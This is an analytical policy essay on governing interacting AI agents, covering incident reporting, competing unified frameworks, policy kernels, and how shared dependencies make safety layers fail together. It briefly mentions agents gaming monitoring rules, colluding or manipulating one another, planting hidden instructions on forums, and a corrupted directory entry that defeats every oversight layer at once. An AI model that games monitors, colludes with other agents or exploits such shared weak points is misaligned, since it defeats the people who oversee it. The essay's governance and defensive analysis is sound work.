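Regulators and insurers need to know how often agents fail together. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities once the postponed rules for these systems take effect. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* lists accountability and early detection of risks among its aims. Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, puts the reporting deadlines at two to fifteen days, depending on the type and severity of the incident.

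The reports may still omit what happened between the agents. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, so information about one incident can be split between them. Each provider also describes only what its own logs contain. If the duplicate order had been a reportable incident, the buyer's supplier might have reported a repeated message, the seller's supplier a normal sale, and the marketplace slow service that afternoon.

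A common incident number would let an authority combine these accounts, but somebody first has to notice that they concern the same event. Nugteren therefore recommends a procedure for joint investigations and a way for users, researchers and civil society groups to report suspected incidents. Sometimes only outsiders, such as applicants whom 20 firms have rejected, can see a pattern across several companies. An open channel would also attract mistaken and malicious reports, so the authority would need staff to check them.

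Companies may hesitate to report an incident if a victim can use the report against them in court. An authority could keep the details confidential and publish only the general lesson, which encourages reporting but may deprive the victim of evidence. One compromise is to protect the company's analysis of what went wrong while giving the victim access to the original logs.

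## Whether one framework can cover everything

If three companies report the same incident under a common number, an investigator can combine their accounts. A single framework could extend this idea to how agents coordinate, how people test and supervise them, and who pays when they cause harm. Whether this is feasible depends on the meaning of "one framework", a phrase people use for four quite different things.

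| Sense | What everyone shares | Example from the hardware marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | The meaning of terms | "Deadline" always means the time of arrival |
| Common technical interfaces | The formats and protocols that connect software | Every order and log entry has a task number in the same format |
| One rulebook | The duties that participants owe | Every seller has to ask before it fills a repeated order |
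| One authority | The body that decides and enforces | The operator can suspend any agent |

A shared set of rules and a single authority can exist without each other. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, most countries share a rulebook, but each is mainly responsible for enforcing it on ships that fly its own flag. A company has one authority over all its departments but may set different spending rules for each.

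A common vocabulary for the risks of multi-agent systems is already emerging, although sharing it doesn't oblige anyone to prevent them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists documents from the United States, Singapore, China and an international group of cyber security agencies that all treat interactions between agents as a distinct source of risk. The Chinese document, for instance, names false outputs that spread from agent to agent, deadlock between conflicting agents and overloaded resources.

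Technical interfaces are converging too. Srinivasan (2026), writing about liability in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points to the MCP and A2A protocols, OpenTelemetry's conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and work on agent identity and discovery at the web standards body W3C.

A single rulebook and a single authority are much further off. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and several of OpenAI's founders have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate foundational AI. The nuclear agency is a weaker precedent than it sounds because it needs states' consent to inspect, and it can refer violations to the UN Security Council but can't punish anyone itself. Nuclear material is also scarce, whereas anyone can run an agent on a rented server. A similar body might supervise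 the few companies that train the leading models, but it is hard to see how it could settle what a purchasing agent owes a supplier.

### What the case for unity supports

One argument for a single framework is that the parts of governance depend on one another. To show that a group of agents is safe, a tester needs a record of what they sent each other, and coordination can produce that record as a by-product. For example, if the purchasing agent sends the carrier a form with a task number, a tester can check the form against written rules. The delivery may go just as well if the agent sends an informal paragraph through an unlogged channel, but the tester would then have nothing to check.

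Assigning responsibility for an agent's actions depends on knowing which person or company is behind it, because a court can't order the agent itself to pay. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that linking an agent's actions to a legal entity also helps others trust the agent and discourages misuse. It proposes shared systems outside the agents for such purposes, since training each agent to behave well doesn't fully determine how agents from many developers will deal with one another.

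Incentives depend on attribution, because an insurer can't charge a careless operator more if it doesn't know whose agent caused the last loss. Tomašev and colleagues expect common standards to turn technical risks into financial ones that insurers, investors and buyers can price. One set of records could serve several purposes. Srinivasan regards OpenTelemetry's conventions as essentially the tracing infrastructure that a liability analysis would need.

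Separate schemes also leave gaps between them. If six platforms each use their own identity format, connecting every pair takes 15 translations, and each translation can lose information. A common format reduces this to six, one per platform. Reid and colleagues warn that incompatible identity systems could lock customers into one vendor, and that no institution has clearly taken on the job of making them work together.

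These arguments make a good case for common identifiers and records, but a much weaker one for a single rulebook and almost none for a single authority. Banks with different lending rules can still send each other money because they use the same payment messages. The point about gaps also supports some common rules, since some gaps concern duties, such as who leads an investigation that spans several providers. But those providers need a common rule only for investigations, not for everything their agents do.

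### Where unity runs into trouble

Nobody can order every agent on the open web to adopt a framework, but a supporter of a single framework could reply that this isn't necessary. The newsletter AI Frontiers suggests requiring agents to show ID only for certain activities, much as people need ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. If banks, companies that rent out AI chips and firms that synthesise biological materials turned away agents without ID, every agent that wanted their services would have to adopt the framework. The requirement wouldn't reach an agent that only posts hidden instructions on a forum, even though its victims would want to know who runs it.

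A unified framework also has to reconcile conflicting aims. Agents coordinate better when they share context, but sharing exposes private information. Tomašev and colleagues propose a permanent ledger of agents' actions for transparency, yet they would hide the monitoring rules so that agents can't game them. They would also insulate the agents' market from the outside world, although the market is only valuable if it affects that world. They call this the leakage problem and suggest a "permeable" sandbox, in which the operator defines and monitors every channel in or out.

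Such conflicts exist whether there is one framework or twenty, and a single framework at least forces somebody to make the choice openly, but one choice won't suit everyone. A hospital may need to keep its agents' records for years, while a toy shop may have no good reason to keep a child's chat for a month. A rulebook can make an exception for each trade, but with enough exceptions it becomes several rulebooks. An interface works better because every log can have a field for its deletion date, even if the dates differ.

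Differences between legal systems are harder to design around. Software can add entries to an append-only ledger but can't delete any, which makes tampering easy to detect. This can conflict with EU data protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A designer could keep names and addresses in a separate database and put only a digital fingerprint of them in the ledger, though whether this satisfies the law may depend on the details. Tomašev and colleagues leave open whether agent markets would cross borders or stay within national economies. Either way, they want common minimum standards so that misaligned agents have no safe haven.

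Ships from many countries use the same tracking signals, which shows that some unity is possible across legal systems. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz suggest starting from the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the OECD-led Hiroshima AI Process. Both would need new principles for interactions between agents, and a treaty binds only the countries that join it.

A framework that everyone uses can also fail everywhere at once. If every marketplace relies on one identity service, a thief who steals its signing key can impersonate any agent in all of them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs some central infrastructure, and that powerful people or a group of agents might capture it and even use it as a weapon. But separate schemes often fail together too, because they run on the same few models and cloud services. Organisations that share a standard can also each write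 their own software for it, which limits the damage from a bug in one program but not from a mistake in the standard.

### Four proposals

Four recent proposals unify different things. The most ambitious is the one from Tomašev and colleagues, whose four layers contain 27 mechanisms:

- Market design sets the rules of interaction, such as deposits and circuit breakers. It also divides the market into compartments, so that an agent that runs code can't directly call one that holds data.
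- Baseline agent safety sets the conditions for entry. An agent needs a certificate of its resistance to attacks and has to renew it periodically as tests improve.
- Monitoring looks for trouble that the rules didn't prevent. Independent human overseers can investigate and intervene.
- Regulation covers liability, insurance, international coordination and measures to keep any group of agents from accumulating too much computing power.

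The scheme depends on an operator that can keep agents out, so each market has a single rulebook and enforcement system. It offers little guidance on agents that never enter such a market.

Reid and colleagues' three levels (one organisation, a federation and the open web) are closer to a common vocabulary. An organisation can use them to work out which safeguards it can apply alone and which depend on others. The study identifies missing duties but does not assign them to anyone, because it deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

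A memo from September takes a more practical approach. It draws on a workshop in Paris that the Cooperative AI Foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) summarises its five actions:

- Identify: develop standard agent IDs and registries of models.
- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude or manipulate one another.
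- Monitor: watch continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed of the agents.
- Report: find and report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and procurement to reward responsible behaviour.

These actions largely overlap with the four layers but don't require a closed market. They also depend on many parties. The workshop brought together 40 experts. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), how to put the actions into practice and who is best placed to carry them out were still on the agenda for a seminar eight days after the memo was announced.

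The Unified Policy Architecture has the narrowest reach and the most detailed design. In Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, staff of the vendor SuperAgentX AI describe a "policy kernel" that checks every significant step an agent takes inside one company. The kernel translates the step into a standard request with four parts: who is acting, what they want to do, to which resource and in what context. It then applies the company's rules:

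Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request, Π is the set of rules and d is the decision, which can be to allow the step, deny it or wait for a person's approval. Γ stands for any obligations that come with the decision, such as writing a log entry or removing personal data. In one example, a purchase of 1.5 million exceeds a threshold of 1 million, so the kernel suspends the work until the finance director approves it. The rules are outside the agent's language model, so a counterparty can't bypass them by persuading the agent.

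In tests on 1,400 scenarios from seven sectors, the kernel made the right decision 94.1% of the time, which leaves about 83 errors. At that rate, a company whose agents make 2,000 requests an hour would get 118 wrong decisions an hour. Raghav and colleagues caution, however, that benchmark accuracy doesn't imply the same performance everywhere. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of safety, because wrongly refusing a purchase usually costs less than wrongly allowing one.

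| Proposal | What it unifies | Who would act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | Rules and enforcement within a market | Market operators, certifiers, overseers and regulators | Arguments and parallels with finance |
| Three levels | Vocabulary | Whoever has authority at each level | A review of studies and consultations with industry |
| Five actions | An agenda, with common IDs | Governments, industry, civil society and researchers | A workshop and parallels with other fields |
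| Unified Policy Architecture | All four senses, but within one company | The company | A benchmark of 1,400 scenarios |

Nobody appears to have tried any of the four as a complete scheme at scale. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. Raghav and colleagues leave large-scale tests to future work and present detailed rules for communication between agents as an extension to the core design. Some parts have long track records elsewhere, as circuit breakers do on stock exchanges. But every order on a stock exchange goes through a known broker, so the circuit breakers' record is only partly relevant to agents whose owners nobody can identify.

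### Layers that fail together

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any single measure to be sufficient, but they argue that the layers together would be robust enough if their failures were largely uncorrelated. A simple calculation shows how much the layers' combined robustness depends on that condition.

Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of failures. If they miss them independently, all four miss the same failure with a probability of

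0.1⁴ = 0.0001

So one failure in 10,000 gets through. Now suppose that in 1% of cases some common cause disables all four layers at once. The probability becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

About one failure in 99 now gets through, roughly a hundred times as many. Improving the layers hardly helps at that point:

| Design | Failures that get through |
|---|---|
| Four independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
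| Four layers with a 1% common cause | 1 in 99 |
| The same, with a fifth layer that the common cause also disables | 1 in 100 |
| The same four layers, but each misses only 5% | 1 in 100 |
| The same four layers, with the common cause halved to 0.5% | 1 in 196 |
| The same four layers, but the common cause spares one of them | 1 in 910 |

A designer who has four decent layers should therefore look for a cause that could make them all fail, instead of adding more layers. If that cause can't affect just one of the layers, about 90% fewer failures get through.

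The layers in this proposal share a central directory by design, which links each agent to its reputation, role and owner. Suppose an attacker changes the directory so that a malicious agent appears to be a trusted one. The market then admits it because of the trusted agent's reputation and safety certificate. The monitor adds its trades to the wrong company's record, and the regulator fines that company. One false entry has weakened all four layers. A spending cap in the payment software would still work, because it doesn't depend on the agent's identity.

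The calculation also overstates the protection the regulatory layer provides by treating it as a filter. Liability and insurance mostly make operators more careful beforehand and compensate victims afterwards. They don't stop a bad order before it reaches the supplier. With only three layers acting in time, one failure in 1,000 gets through, even if the layers fail independently.

An operator can test for common causes in a sandbox by switching off the directory or corrupting an entry, then counting how many safeguards stop working. It can also plant 1,000 failures and record which layers miss each one, since testing each layer separately would not reveal a common cause. If the layers were independent, an average of about 0.1 of the 1,000 failures would get past all of them, while a common cause affecting 1% of cases would raise that to about ten. This comparison works only if the planted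 failures include the common cause about as often as it occurs in real use.

### One purchase under each proposal

For comparison, suppose again that a company lowered its agent's spending limit from 20,000 to 10,000 dollars during a negotiation, and the agent closed the deal at 14,000 dollars.

The Unified Policy Architecture would probably have stopped this purchase if the order had to pass through the kernel and the kernel looked up the current limit. A rule would have compared the amount in the request with the 10,000-dollar limit. If the kernel had used a limit copied on the first day, it would have repeated the agent's mistake. A general rule like the one for purchases above 1 million wouldn't have helped, since 14,000 is far below that threshold. The kernel also couldn't have cancelled the order once the supplier had accepted it.

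Only some of the 27 mechanisms in the four layers could have stopped the purchase. Tomašev and colleagues want a person to verify financial transactions before they affect the outside world, which would have worked if that person had known about the new limit. A smart contract could have withheld payment, but only if it had rechecked the limit at the end. Circuit breakers detect unusual patterns, and one order for servers isn't unusual. A deposit wouldn't have helped either, because the injured party was the buyer, which would have paid the deposit for its own agent.

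The three levels are a way of choosing safeguards, so they wouldn't have stopped anything by themselves. But applying them would have shown the company that it couldn't reverse a marketplace deal on its own, so it had to catch mistakes before the agent committed to one.

Of the five actions, evaluation would have been the most useful, if the tests had included a change of limit. A marketplace's monitor could have caught the order only if it had access to the limit, which buyers prefer to keep secret. Afterward, agent IDs would have shown whose agent it was, and an incident report would have warned other companies with the same weakness. An insurer might also have required a new check of authority before every order.

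The narrowest proposal does best here because the mistake happened inside one company. It would do badly in the case where 30,000 household agents rush to leave an electricity retailer. Even if every household had its own policy kernel, each kernel would approve its own household's switch, and only the wider monitoring in the four layers and the five actions could detect the total number of switches. The two kinds of check work well together and can have different owners. They need to share only a way to tell which switches belong to which household.

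### Several centres with a common minimum

Polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies make rules within one domain, is the middle position. It gives up one authority and one complete rulebook but keeps common interfaces and some common terms. A payment network, a marketplace and a registry could each govern the agents that use them. To work together, they would have to share at least:

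- identifiers that the other bodies can look up, so that an agent suspended in one marketplace can't return under a new name in the next;
- the meaning of the few terms that cross between them, such as "authorised" and "delivered";
- task numbers and a time format, so that investigators can join their logs;
- prompt notice of cancelled credentials and of incidents;
- a way to settle disputes between the bodies themselves.

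They could still differ in their fees, penalties, tests and privacy rules.

Much of this could build on existing arrangements. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Kyosovska, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in a recent policy dialogue favoured this approach and described transparency and disclosure as the foundation of voluntary frameworks. Disclosure matters here because a registry can't sensibly accept another registry's credentials without knowing how the other one checks applicants.

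Accepting one another's credentials has a price. Suppose ten registries do so, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of issuing credentials to an impostor. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

Suppose ten registries accept each other's credentials, and each has a 1% chance per year of being fooled by an impostor. An impostor who fools any one of them is accepted by all ten, so the risk is higher than with a single registry of the same quality. Having several registries does limit the damage from outages, because most agents are unaffected when one goes offline. Polycentric governance therefore isn't automatically more robust than a central scheme. A reasonable precaution is to accept outside credentials on their own only for small purchases and require a second check for large ones.

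Reputation scores are riskier to share than identifiers. Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is building a federated registry in which many operators contribute signals about agents' accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. One owner's agents may praise each other, and Reid and colleagues point out that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarise feedback. If registries exchange only the final score, an error in one of them spreads to the rest. It would be safer to exchange the facts behind the score, such as how many orders an agent cancelled, and let each registry calculate its own score.

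Governments can help such bodies form without writing all their rules. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law should also build the institutions that generate and implement rules. Examples include registration and identification of autonomous agents, and "regulatory markets". Tomašev and colleagues, who also favour regulatory markets, describe them as licensed private bodies, such as auditors and insurers, competing to provide oversight. A government might require that fewer than one purchase in 10,000 exceeds an agent's authority, and leave the private regulators to work out how. Operators may choose the most lenient regulator, so the government has to measure results itself and withdraw licences from regulators that miss the target. This again requires records in a common format.

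Emergencies are the hardest case for governance by several centres, because somebody may need to slow agents on many platforms at once. Reid and colleagues see a model in the way computer emergency response teams coordinate during cyberattacks. But sharing warnings multiplies false alarms. One platform may tolerate 43 false alarms a month, but if ten platforms each raise that many and react to each other's, each must handle 430 a month, or about 14 a day. A warning from one platform should therefore at most slow activity on the others, and a full pause should require confirmation from a second platform. The platforms can agree on this procedure by contract, but a contract between them can't protect them from lawsuits by outsiders whose business they interrupt. That protection would require legislation in each country where they have customers, so even a system with many centres depends on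 governments adopting at least one compatible rule.
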